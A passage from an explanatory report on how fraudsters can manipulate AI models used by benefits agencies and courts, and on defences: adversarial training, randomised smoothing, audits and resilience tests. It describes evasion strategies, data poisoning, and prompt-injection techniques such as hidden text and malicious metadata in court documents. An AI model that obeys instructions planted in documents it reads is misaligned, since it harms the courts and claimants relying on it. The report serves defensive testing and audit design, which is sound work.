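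To detect an exploit within half a day, an agency would therefore need software that watches for unusual numbers of similar claims, or for scores bunching just below the threshold. An alarm from this software would not prove that any one claim is false, so it would justify a temporary check but not a refusal.

A constant 100 claims a day is also unrealistic, because a cautious group would start small and expand when the money arrived. If it began with one claim a day and doubled the rate every 15 days, it would take about $1.1 million in 105 days, most of it near the end. Cutting the window to 60.5 days would reduce the loss by 88%, to about $133,000, compared with a 42% reduction at a constant rate. Early detection prevents a larger share of the loss when the fraud is growing, but it is also harder, because there are only a handful of claims to find in the first week.

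### Do attackers always win the race?

An agency that relies only on retraining its models to counter exploits will probably fall behind attackers, as the history of broken defences suggests. Attackers need only one weakness, they choose when to start, and they find the next gap faster than the agency can repair a model.

But before an agency puts a model into service, it can run the same automated attacks on it that an outsider would. The agency has the weights, the past claims and the outcomes. It also sees each score immediately, so it can test thousands of invented claims overnight, while an outsider may wait days for each decision. And because it knows which fields it checks against other records, it can concentrate on the changes that a claimant could really make.

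Results on software suggest that AI can help with repairs as well. *BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested AI agents on attacking and fixing real software systems. Three commercial coding agents patched 87.5% to 90% of the flaws they were given but exploited only 32.5% to 57.5%. Custom-designed agents were more balanced, exploiting 17.5% to 67.5% and patching 25% to 60%. The patch scores measure whether an agent can write a repair and exclude the weeks an institution might spend approving and installing it. Patching a program is also easier than retraining a fraud model that has to stay fair to people who aren't committing fraud.

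Attackers do not use every weakness that somebody finds. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for flaws in general. The report also examined 495 software flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.43% of these on or before the day the flaw was published, down from 28.93% in 2025.

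These figures cover only detected attacks, and evasion of a fraud model is much harder to detect than a break-in. They show that discovery doesn't automatically lead to exploitation, but they don't show that agencies are safe.

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed would put more pressure on a slow agency. From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious software flaws, after which it will presumably publish details even if no fix is ready. If researchers applied the same rule to a public body that needs 60 days to replace a model, the weakness would be public for a month before the replacement arrived. A stopgap that takes five days would be in place before publication.

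An agency that pays money can also stop a payment after wrongly approving it. If it holds every payment for three days and introduces the stopgap after 5.5 days, it can recheck the last three days of claims before paying them, which reduces the loss from $220,000 to $100,000. A six-day hold would prevent the loss entirely.

The hold is nearly useless without quick detection. With a 105-day window, a three-day hold saves only $120,000 of the $4.2 million. It also delays every honest claimant, which is hard to defend when the payment is meant for people who cannot wait. The agency could hold only the risky payments, but if it uses the exploited model to choose them, it will release the fraudulent ones. Choosing payments at random, or by a rule based on something the model doesn't score, would avoid that problem.

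An agency can sometimes reduce its loss by recovering money after payment. If the agency in the example got back a quarter of what it had paid, its loss would fall from $4.2 million to $3.15 million. Agencies can realistically recover money from a regulated firm with a known address and assets, but not from a group that used invented identities and moved the money abroad. Losses mount fastest in large organised fraud.

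Some decisions can't be held or reversed so easily. A traveller with a morphed passport may have crossed the border and disappeared before anybody improves the detector. Repairing the application process prevents new cases, but passports already issued remain usable until they expire or somebody finds and cancels them. For these systems, the agency has to count how long its past mistakes last as well as the time until repair, and checking old approvals may matter as much as retraining the model.

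## Which defences hold, and what do they cost the public?

An agency can make manipulation harder by changing the model or by changing the process around it. Researchers have studied changes to the model for a decade, mostly using photographs, and these changes usually make it less accurate. Changes to the process probably suit a benefits agency better, but they often subject honest applicants to delays, paperwork or wrongful suspicion.

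### Training on attacked cases

The best-tested defence inside a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers to the attacked cases. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. The developer looks for

the θ that minimises the average of max L(θ, x + d, y), taking the maximum over every change d in S.

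Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training case, y for its correct label and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the allowed change that maximises the loss, and the developer chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss. In practice, a program attacks a batch of cases with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered cases, and repeats this many times.

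If the largest loss that allowed changes can cause on a case is small enough, none of them can fool the model on that case. A gradient attack finds a large loss, but it may not be the largest. Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept reaching similar losses. This is good evidence, though not proof, that much worse changes are rare.

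Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. It held up best of the nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested in 2018. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 later models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with ordinary classifiers. ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10 and has 1,000 categories.

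| Pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The attack could change each pixel by about 3% of its range on CIFAR-10 and half that on ImageNet. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. On the same unaltered pictures, the CIFAR-10 models tested against this attack were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

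There is less evidence about forms. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and limited the attacks to six fields an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan. Undefended models scored about 0.90 for ranking good borrowers above bad ones. The attacks reduced this to 0.86–0.88, a fairly small drop.

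After adversarial training, the score on attacks of the same kind rose to between 0.95 and 0.98, which means the models ranked falsified applications more accurately than honest ones. This is suspicious, because falsifying an application shouldn't make it more informative. The models had probably learned to recognise traces that the attack program leaves, which a fraudster using another method wouldn't leave. Training on gradient attacks also gave little protection against random corruption of the same fields. Training on a mixture of attacks protected more evenly and preserved performance on honest applications, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller for forms than for photographs.

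Where a defence does lower accuracy, each percentage point lost means 14,000 more wrong answers on 1.4 million advances a year, and some of those flag honest people. The agency also pays for extra computing each time it trains or retrains the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) estimates that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

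### A guarantee measured in pixels

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The most widely applicable is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) made its guarantee much more precise. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change then makes little difference because the noise masks it.

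Let σ be the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed answer can't change as long as the alteration is shorter, in straight-line distance, than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With two categories, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "flag", then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 99% are, R is 1.16. The guarantee covers every attack within a distance R, including attacks not yet invented.

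This defence has two drawbacks. First, more noise gives a larger radius but obscures the input. At a radius of 1.0, which is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 37% of ImageNet pictures, and the model's ordinary accuracy was only 57%. Second, the program has to estimate p₁ by classifying many copies. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) note that this took up to 100,000 runs per picture, or more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 pictures. They trained a second model to predict the result in a single run, with almost the same certified accuracy.

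Guarantees for images have also become stronger. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10 when the changes to all the pixels add up to at most 1.0, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method it lists. The new method treats the model as linear near each image, so the strength of its guarantee presumably depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

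None of this helps much with a claim form. In the toy claim model, the flagged claim for £1,500 lies 0.59 from the boundary. Cohen and colleagues note that a linear model like this one needs no smoothing, because that distance is already a guarantee. But using an old bank account changes that field by 1, and removing another claim from the address also changes a field by at least 1, so the guarantee covers neither change. It only ensures that a claimant can't clear the flag just by asking for up to £590 less.

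The distance is also arbitrary. Measuring the amount in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would change every radius without changing the claim. A false claim, unlike an altered photograph, doesn't have to stay close to an original.

Fitting the noise to the data can help certify records. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested this on records of computer network traffic. On one dataset, ordinary noise certified 4% of records and fitted noise certified 76%. On another, ordinary noise already certified 98%, and on a third, neither kind certified more than 5%. All these figures are for the same noise strength and a small radius of 0.05.

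Smoothing would also make decisions harder to explain. An official would have to tell a claimant that the model flagged most of several thousand randomly altered versions of the claim, many of which describe circumstances no real claimant has.

### Scores that only warning signs can move

A monotone model suits a form better. Its designers choose which fields count as warning signs and constrain the score so that it never falls when one of them increases. People can then lower the score only by removing or hiding a warning sign, not by adding something reassuring.

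Raff and colleagues describe an attack that exploited the opposite design. The antivirus product Cylance used a list of trusted software to avoid false alarms. Researchers worked out what the list contained and inserted enough pieces of it into malicious files to outweigh the malicious code, which they left in place. The product accepted the files as harmless.

The toy claim model is already monotone, because all three of its weights are positive. Suppose the agency adds a term, −0.9r, where r is 1 if the claimant attaches a landlord's letter. The flagged claim's score drops from 0.8 to −0.1, so a forged letter would get it through. A monotone version would ignore the letter, so the fraudster would have to change the bank account, the address or the amount.

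Such a model is easier to explain, since each warning sign always counts in the same direction. But it ignores some useful evidence, which harms honest people with unusual circumstances. If someone opened a new account after leaving a violent partner, a supporting letter couldn't offset the warning sign, so an official would need to read it. An agency could soften the rule by giving credit only for facts it has confirmed itself. Some fields also have no consistent direction. Fraud might be common, for example, among people who report either very few or very many working hours.

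Monotonicity doesn't protect against hiding. A fraud group that can obtain an old bank account will still get a lower score.

### When a robust model is worth its errors

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations should improve the process around a model before paying for a robust one. (Raff and Benaroch also worked on the study of company accounts described earlier.) They compare the two choices with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of all cases that are attacks and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks don't raise the robust model's error rate, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes only if

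z < pA.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are under attack, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must be more than 94.05% accurate. Few image classifiers on the leaderboard come that close to an ordinary model.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs may differ. If an attack costs c and an ordinary mistake costs e, their equation becomes

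z < cpA / (e(1 − p) + cp).

For a benefits agency, c might be the £570 of an average advance. Suppose most ordinary mistakes are honest people wrongly flagged, and the agency counts each as £50 of staff time. The robust model is then worthwhile even if it loses up to 9.8 points of accuracy. If the agency counts a wrongful flag as equal to a stolen advance, the limit falls back to 0.95 points. The result therefore depends mainly on how much weight the agency gives to delaying an honest person who needs money urgently, a harm the agency doesn't suffer itself.

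The calculation also supports their main recommendation. If checks outside the model stop four fifths of the attacks, p falls to 0.2%. Even if each wrongful flag costs £50, the robust model can then lose only 2.1 points before it does more harm than good.

Raff and colleagues' survey of eight publicised attacks includes one on a government. A tax office in China used face recognition to approve invoices, and fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to obtain $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign with. A stolen photograph would then not have been enough, but people who can't travel to an office would be shut out unless the agency offers an alternative.

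Parts of Raff and colleagues' argument don't apply well to benefits systems. They call white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to cause harm. But an insider or contractor may already have the access, and investigators might trace a directly altered record more easily than advice to friends on how to get a low score. The paper also treats poisoning as unrealistic and recommends digitally signing each training record together with its label, but a signature, like other records of provenance, can't show that a claim was true.

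Raff and colleagues say governments and banks are at special risk because hostile states have the resources to try many attacks. They advise public bodies to assess each model's exposure, make the highest-risk models more robust, and reduce the remaining risk by changing the process.

### Checks, limits and chance

Checking a field against an independent record removes it from the attacker's control. If the bank tells the agency when an account opened, a claimant can't lower the score by giving a false date. The earlier attacks on card payments and loans showed that this helps much more with some models than with others.

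The burden of record checks falls on people without records. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* cites Federal Reserve figures showing that roughly 11% of American adults have no credit record or too little credit history for a score, and that Black and Hispanic people are more likely to be in this group. If the same share of 9,800 honest claimants had no matching record, 1,078 would need another way to prove their circumstances. An agency that treated a missing record as a warning sign would flag these people for being poor, newly arrived or paid in cash.

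Limiting repeated attempts also makes an attack harder. If a defence stops 90% of single attempts, cutting each attacker's independent tries from ten to three raises the share of attackers it stops from 35% to 73%. A limit for each person does little against a group with hundreds of stolen identities. A limit for each address or bank account works better, but it also affects hostel residents and large families. Honest people also need another attempt if they filled in the form wrongly or their circumstances have changed. The agency could instead let people apply as often as they like but send the third application to an official, so they could still apply but would no longer get a fast automatic answer.

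Randomising the threshold makes each decision less informative to an attacker. In the toy model with a fixed threshold, a group with a recently changed account and one other claim at its address can ask for up to £750 without being flagged. If the agency instead draws a new threshold for each claim, uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, the chance of a flag rises steadily from almost zero for a very small claim to 50% at £750 and 100% at £1,500. If the agency refuses every flagged claim, the group can expect at most £375 per claim on average, half what it got before. It would also need about 100 claims at a single amount to estimate the chance of a flag to within ten percentage points, whereas five claims were enough to find the fixed limit.

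This defence treats honest claimants arbitrarily. Of two people who make identical requests for £750, one gets the money at once and the other waits for a review. Any reason the agency gives the second person for the wait applies equally to the first. If a refused claimant gets a new draw by applying again, they can keep applying until they get a favourable one, so the agency should keep the same draw for each person for some time.

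Changing the model regularly makes an attacker's knowledge outdated. Raff and colleagues mention retraining every quarter, though they call it a slow method. On that schedule, a group that finds a gap in 15 days could use it for about 75 more. More frequent changes would shorten that period, but people who apply in different months may get different answers, and an appeal panel needs to know which version scored the claim.

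Delaying payment gives the agency time to catch mistakes, but almost everyone who waits is honest. In the earlier example of 4,000 claims a day, 100 of them bad, a three-day hold delays payment to 39 honest people for each bad claim it might stop.

### What random audits can do

A random audit picks claims by lottery, whatever their score, and checks them thoroughly. Nobody can avoid selection by shaping a claim, copying the model or poisoning its data, because the lottery uses neither the claim's contents nor the model.

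Random audits find few frauds for the effort. In the example of 10,000 requests with 200 fraudsters, auditing a random 1,000 would find about 20 frauds and include 980 honest people. With a threshold of 0.8, the model flagged 120 frauds and 180 honest people.

Random audits show how much fraud the model misses. Suppose an agency audits 300 randomly chosen claims that its model passed and finds no fraud. If 1% or more of all passed claims were fraudulent, the chance of finding none would be at most about 5%. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits in every setting because they put an upper limit on p, the share of attacks, which the agency can use to decide whether a robust model is worthwhile. The audits also give the agency correctly labelled examples for training, including kinds of fraud that the current model misses.

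Random checks burden honest people, but every group faces the same chance of selection, whereas the advances model refers older people far more often. The agency can also explain its choice easily, since it can truthfully tell people that it picked them at random. But the same check may take one claimant ten minutes and another several days, if the second has to gather payslips from three employers.

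### When lying stops paying

Audits can also deter lies before anyone tells them. Let q be the probability of an audit, G the gain from an undetected lie and F the penalty on top of repaying the money. Assume that an audit always uncovers a lie. A person who cares only about money has no reason to lie if

qF > (1 − q)G.

The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the gain weighted by the chance of no audit. Rearranging gives q > G/(G + F). For a false advance of £570, the agency needs to audit more than the following share of claims:

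| Penalty on top of repayment | Share to audit | Audits a year, for 1.4 million advances |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 100% | 1,400,000 |
| £570 | 50% | 700,000 |
| £2,280 | 20% | 280,000 |
| £5,130 | 10% | 140,000 |
| £56,430 | 1% | 14,000 |

If caught fraudsters only have to repay the money, lying costs them nothing unless the agency audits everyone. If audits uncover only half of all lies, the agency must audit twice as large a share of people to deter lying. In that case, with a penalty of £570, a liar would be no worse off on average than an honest person even if the agency audited everyone.

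The calculation works for people the agency can find and punish, but not for a group using invented identities, which pays no penalty and keeps whatever it has already received. An audit stops this group's claim only if it happens before payment. If each claim costs the group £50 to submit, the group still makes money until the agency audits more than 91% of claims before paying them. Random audits can still reveal the group, but deterring it requires identity checks that make each claim much more expensive to submit.

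### Choosing whom to audit

Many benefits pay different amounts, so the agency also has to decide which claims to audit most. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model this as a game. Each applicant has a true type i, such as an income bracket, and reports a type k, which may be false. The agency pays the amount set for the reported type and publishes in advance the probability pₖ that it will audit each kind of report. An honest applicant receives pay(i), and a liar can expect

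pay(k) − pₖ × pen(k),

where pen(k) is everything an audit takes from someone caught lying, including the original payment. If the honest payment is zero, this gives the same condition as the table. When applicants are equally happy with several choices, Das and colleagues assume they make whichever is worst for the agency.

In the paper's two-type example, half the applicants are low types, entitled to 1, and half are high types, entitled to 2. A low type caught claiming to be high pays a penalty of 4. If the chance of being caught is p, a low type who lies expects 2 − 4p, which is less than the honest payment of 1 only if p is above 25%. Below that, every low type lies. The agency's payoff, which includes the social value of paying the right people, is 0.25 when p is exactly 25%, but nearly 1.875 just above it. A slightly inadequate audit programme can therefore achieve almost nothing.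 There is also no exact optimum, because 25.1% beats 26% and 25.01% beats 25.1%, but 25% itself does not deter lying.

A limited budget has the same kind of sharp threshold. With 100 applicants, the agency needs enough staff for more than 25 audits, because all 100 might claim the higher amount. Once lying is unprofitable, only the 50 applicants entitled to the higher amount claim it, and the agency performs about 13 audits. Cutting the half of the staff who then seem unnecessary would bring the lying back.

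In the general model, applicants entitled to less than a certain amount lie and those entitled to more tell the truth, because a lie is worth the same to everyone, while the truth is worth more to people with larger entitlements. This threshold lets Das and colleagues find a nearly optimal audit plan quickly. Computing time grows with the square of the number of types, so even 200 brackets are manageable. If the agency doesn't know how many applicants of each type to expect, a learning version tries different plans over successive rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed plan shrinks towards zero.

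An agency gains nothing by adjusting audit rates after seeing the mix of reports, compared with a well-chosen fixed plan, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. If a benefit pays the same amount to everyone who qualifies, the agency can choose whom to audit by a simple lottery, because auditing all successful applicants at the same rate minimises the temptation to lie.

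The best audit plan sometimes allows some applicants to lie. For example, when nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment, paying everyone that amount can be cheaper than checking. In simulations, a plan that maximised the agency's own payoff involved more audits and allowed fewer lies than one that maximised the combined welfare of the agency and applicants.

Das and colleagues illustrate the model with the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays people whose countable assets are below $2,000, but they don't test the model on real applicants. Real claimants rarely know the chance of an audit, and some people who qualify may not apply if they fear one.

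The model's most important assumption is that audits are never wrong. Under that assumption, raising penalties can't reduce either the agency's payoff or total welfare, since the agency can deter the same lies with fewer audits. The paper leaves imperfect verification for future work, but audit errors could reverse the result for a benefits agency. Suppose 2% of audits wrongly conclude that an honest person lied, and almost all of the 1.4 million applicants are honest. With a £570 penalty and half of all claims audited, the agency wrongly fines about 14,000 people a total of £8 million. With a £5,130 penalty and a tenth of claims audited, it wrongly fines only 2,800 people, but the fines total £14.4 million, and few people who need an advance could afford to pay £5,130.

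Those mistakes would probably fall most often on people who can't produce verified records. An agency can protect them by asking again when records are missing, and by imposing the penalty only when an official has evidence of a deliberate lie. This makes a lie less likely to be penalised, so the agency has to audit more people to deter the same amount of fraud.

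## What would a resilience test of an administrative AI system involve?

A resilience test is a planned exercise in which an agency attacks its own decision pipeline to check its defences before somebody else attacks them. It measures how badly the pipeline fails, how soon staff notice and how quickly they repair it.

### Deciding what to attack

The testers begin by listing everything outsiders can influence. For a benefits system, this includes answers on the form, uploaded documents, phone calls that change a claimant's details, the recorded outcomes of past claims and any data the agency buys. The list should also include routes that bypass the model. In the US, callers redirected pensioners' benefits by phone, which even a perfect fraud score would not have prevented.

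The testers then write a threat model for each likely attacker. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), described earlier, gives teams a common vocabulary. For example, a threat model might describe an organised group that wants to profit from false claims for advances. The group knows the form and the published rules, has 60 stolen identities, and can choose any answer that the agency doesn't check against another record.

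The threat model also has to define success. Getting one false claim paid would be too easy a goal, because every fraud model misses some ordinary fraud. In this report's first example, the model missed 80 of 200 fraudsters who weren't trying to manipulate it. At that rate, a group that sent ten ordinary false claims would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one past the model. Profit is a more useful goal. If each claim costs £50 to submit and each advance pays £570, a group that submits 60 claims makes a profit once the agency pays six of them.

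Next, the testers set the attacker's budget in queries, time and money. For this group it might be 60 claims, 30 days and £3,000. If each decision takes three days, the group can learn from at most ten rounds of results. Testers with an unlimited budget would nearly always find a weakness, and almost any system would look safe against a tiny budget, so the agency should fix the budget before the test to prevent anyone from reducing it to get a better result.

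### Building a safe copy

Attacking the live system could pay out real money or delay real claimants, so testers need a separate copy for most of the work. The copy should use the same model version, threshold, fixed rules and document-reading software as the live system. Testers can check that the two match by running 1,000 past claims through both and comparing the scores.

Testers can run the attacks most safely with invented records, since nobody's privacy is at stake. These records are less suitable for measuring how many honest people the model flags, because they may lack the unusual combinations of circumstances that cause wrongful flags. To measure that, testers need real past claims with names removed and access tightly restricted.

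The test copy also needs realistic substitutes for the outside records it checks claims against. If its simulated bank never recognises an account, every false claim will fail, including any that the real system would accept.

Anyone who steals the copy of the model can practise attacking it in private, so the agency should keep the copy on isolated computers and delete it after the test. The agency also has to keep the invented claims out of its training data, or they could poison the next model.

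### From the model to the whole pipeline

Testers should first attack the model with full access to its weights, because this finds weaknesses quickly. They then repeat the attack with only the information a real outsider would have. Both attacks should change linked fields together and leave alone any fields an outsider can't alter. To test for poisoning, testers add false outcomes to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and check whether cases with the chosen pattern now pass. If the pipeline includes a language model, they also submit documents containing instructions to the model.

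Testing the model alone can give a misleading success rate. Suppose 40% of the testers' false claims avoid a flag and the agency pays them automatically. Officials review the other 60% and wrongly approve 30% of those. The share paid is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%, compared with the 40% that avoided a flag. Other checks after the review could lower this figure.

The agency can measure what reviewers do by mixing false claims into their normal work and blocking the payments at the last step. Reviewers should not know which claims are false, because they would check those more carefully than usual. The agency can tell staff that an exercise will take place during the year without giving the date, and promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. The exercise takes time away from real claimants, since reviewing 200 false claims at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

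After the first round, the agency fixes the weaknesses the testers found, and the testers attack again knowing exactly how the fixes work. Repeating the original attack would show only whether the agency had blocked it. In the earlier toy example, an agency gave more weight to the number of claims from an address, and the group got through again by moving to an address with fewer claims.

### What to measure

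Five measures cover most of what an agency needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate at a stated budget | Campaigns that reach the goal within the budget, divided by all campaigns |
| Cost per success | Everything the attackers spent, including on failures, divided by the number of successes |
| Time to detection | From the first success until staff recognise the attack |
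| Time to repair | From recognition until a working repair is in the live system |
| Change in wrongful flags, by group | The share of a group's honest claims flagged after the repair, minus the share before |

A campaign is one attacker's whole effort within the budget, such as the group's 60 claims. A success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it. To calculate the cost per success, the testers should count each paid claim as a success. If a campaign costs £3,000 and the agency pays two claims, each success costs the attacker £1,500 and brings in an advance of only £570.

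The two times add up to the exposure window. The agency can measure the second accurately only by taking a real repair through its approval process. An estimate from the project team will probably be too short, because it leaves out the weeks a repair spends waiting for a signature.

The last measure guards against the easiest way to pass the other tests, which is to flag nearly everyone. Testers should score the same honest claims before and after the repair. Suppose the old model flagged eight of 400 honest claims from older people, and the new one flags those eight and 12 more, raising the rate from 2% to 5%. Because the claims are identical, the repair must have caused all 12 new flags. But a rise of one percentage point would be only four claims in a sample of 400, too few to draw firm conclusions about the wider group, so agencies need thousands of honest claims from each large group.

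### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose 300 attacks all fail. If each attack was independent and had the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result was (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For n failures, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 attempts fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.99%. If the rate were higher, the testers would probably have seen at least one success.

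A 1% success rate can still matter, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

More seriously, real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose a claimant can request up to £750 without being flagged, as in the toy claim model. A tester who submitted 300 claims for £1,500 would fail every time and could report an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. If the tester instead halved the claim after the first failure, the second attempt would succeed.

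The testers should therefore count whole campaigns instead of single attempts, and allow the attacker to learn within each one. The same formula applies, but campaigns take longer, so there are usually fewer of them:

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A program can run 300 campaigns against a copy of a model, but few agencies could put that many through human review, so the evidence about reviewers will nearly always be weaker than the evidence about the software.

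A set of 300 campaigns may amount to far fewer independent trials if many of them use the same methods. If testers try 30 small variations on each of ten methods, and all the variations of a method succeed or fail together, the testers have run only ten independent trials. The bound also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, so it does not cover attackers who use a method the testers didn't think of.

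### Brazil's plan for auditing court AI

Brazil's National Council of Justice has described what it would test in some detail. In CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), the June guidance on prompt injection, it recommends that courts audit both the model and the software that prepares documents for it. The auditors would submit petitions, PDFs, images and document collections containing:

- hidden text, tiny fonts and low contrast
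- manipulative metadata and comments
- overlapping objects, invisible layers and text outside the visible page
- active links
- images that cause text recognition software to misread them
- malicious passages in the collections that a tool searches for answers

The auditors would then check whether the system handles each document as the guidance recommends, and whether this makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a case file.

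Most of these attacks hide text, and the list leaves out visible instructions. CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), the Council's unanimous decision approving the guidance, mentions an earlier study that also covered manipulated expert reports and attempts to extract confidential data. The audit list names neither, so a court that treated it as complete would miss some known threats.

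CNJ wants to use Sinapses, its national AI platform, to decide which systems to examine. It proposes adding at least 15 fields to each system's entry. Eight describe the system and its exposure: its purpose, its model type, its links to case management systems, how it handles confidential data, whether it processes outside documents, and whether it uses generative AI, text recognition or searchable knowledge bases. Five cover protection: output filters, separation of suspicious content, audit trails, human supervision and incident response. The other two record the system's history of adversarial tests and whether it is awaiting approval or already in use.

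These fields would help auditors choose systems, but auditors would learn little from them about how well each system resists attack. A court could fill in the test history with a date and leave out the number of attacks, the attacker's budget and the result. Many systems might also be missing, since courts had registered only about a third of their projects.

The depth of an audit would depend on risk, with the most attention going to systems that read outside documents, use generative AI, or produce summaries, drafts, classifications or recommendations. These criteria are sensible, but they won't shorten the list of priority systems much. More than two in five of the projects in CNJ's survey summarise documents, and all of those would probably be on it.

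The Council also warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. The warning is statistically sound, because ten failed attack campaigns are compatible with a success rate of one in four. The Council recommends adaptive tests, varied scenarios and regular repetition. This guidance describes what a future test protocol should contain, but doesn't set a minimum number of attacks, an attacker budget or a pass mark.

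### Have Brazil's audits begun?

No Brazilian court appears to have published the results of such an audit. In June, CNJ suggested organising the audits under Justiça [+Segura], a court cybersecurity programme run with the United Nations Development Programme. Regular audits come in the last of the guidance's three stages.

Courts have acted on the problem in other ways. Paraíba's state court adopted new protections for its AI tools on 21 July, according to PB Agora's *Prompt Injection*. The Superior Court of Justice's technology committee took note of the Council's recommendations at a meeting on 12 August, but the minutes, STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026), don't mention an audit. The court was already using its new AI computers to look for prompt injection.

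Bonin reports that in November Luis Felipe Salomão, a judge on the court, said all the systems affecting daily work had barriers against this kind of fraud. He may be right, but the court doesn't know how many hidden commands the barriers have missed. An audit could estimate this by planting 100 hidden commands in test documents and counting how many the court's software catches, provided that real commands are no harder to find than the planted ones.

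### A test bed and a bank exercise

Agencies can use Dioptra, a free tool from NIST, rather than build all their testing software themselves. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets testers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. A team could run the same attacks on a fraud model before and after a repair and compare the results, or keep the model fixed and try several defences.

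SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that open development of Dioptra began in 2022 and that it left pre-release in July 2024. NIST was still presenting it at its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* in January 2026. NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, says Dioptra's immediate focus is the security and resilience of machine learning, though testers can add other measurements. In July 2024, NIST said Dioptra had user logins but that access controls were "coming soon". An agency that wants to load real claims into a shared installation should check whether these controls have been added.

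Dioptra tests models, so an agency would still have to find out what its reviewers do and how long its approvals take. Banking offers a better example of testing a whole organisation. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, specialists study who might attack a particular bank and then imitate their attacks on its live systems. A small group inside the bank knows about the exercise, but the staff who defend its systems don't. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the exercise together.

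An agency could copy TIBER-EU's secrecy, research into real attackers and joint review, but other parts transfer less well. Bank testers mainly try to break into systems, while someone manipulating a benefits model may only have to submit a form. TIBER-EU also has no pass or fail result, because its purpose is to help the bank improve. An agency deciding whether to put a model into service needs a pass mark as well as a list of lessons.

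### How much testers need to see

Suppliers often resist giving outsiders access to a model because they want to protect trade secrets or personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different combinations of the three.

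In one task, the auditors estimated how differently a model treats two groups, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. The gap between groups was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger auditor networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's final answers, and more answers give better averages. To measure wrongful flags by group, testers should therefore insist on being able to run many claims through the system.

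The second task was to spot a developer who secretly replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different one. An auditor who saw only the final decision scored 0.50 at telling false answers from honest ones, which is no better than chance (1 is perfect). More queries and computing power made no difference. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 to the auditor's result, averaged over the other resources, and seeing its internal layers added about 0.11 more. Testers who suspect a supplier of cheating therefore need to see inside the model, though even then the average was only about 0.69.

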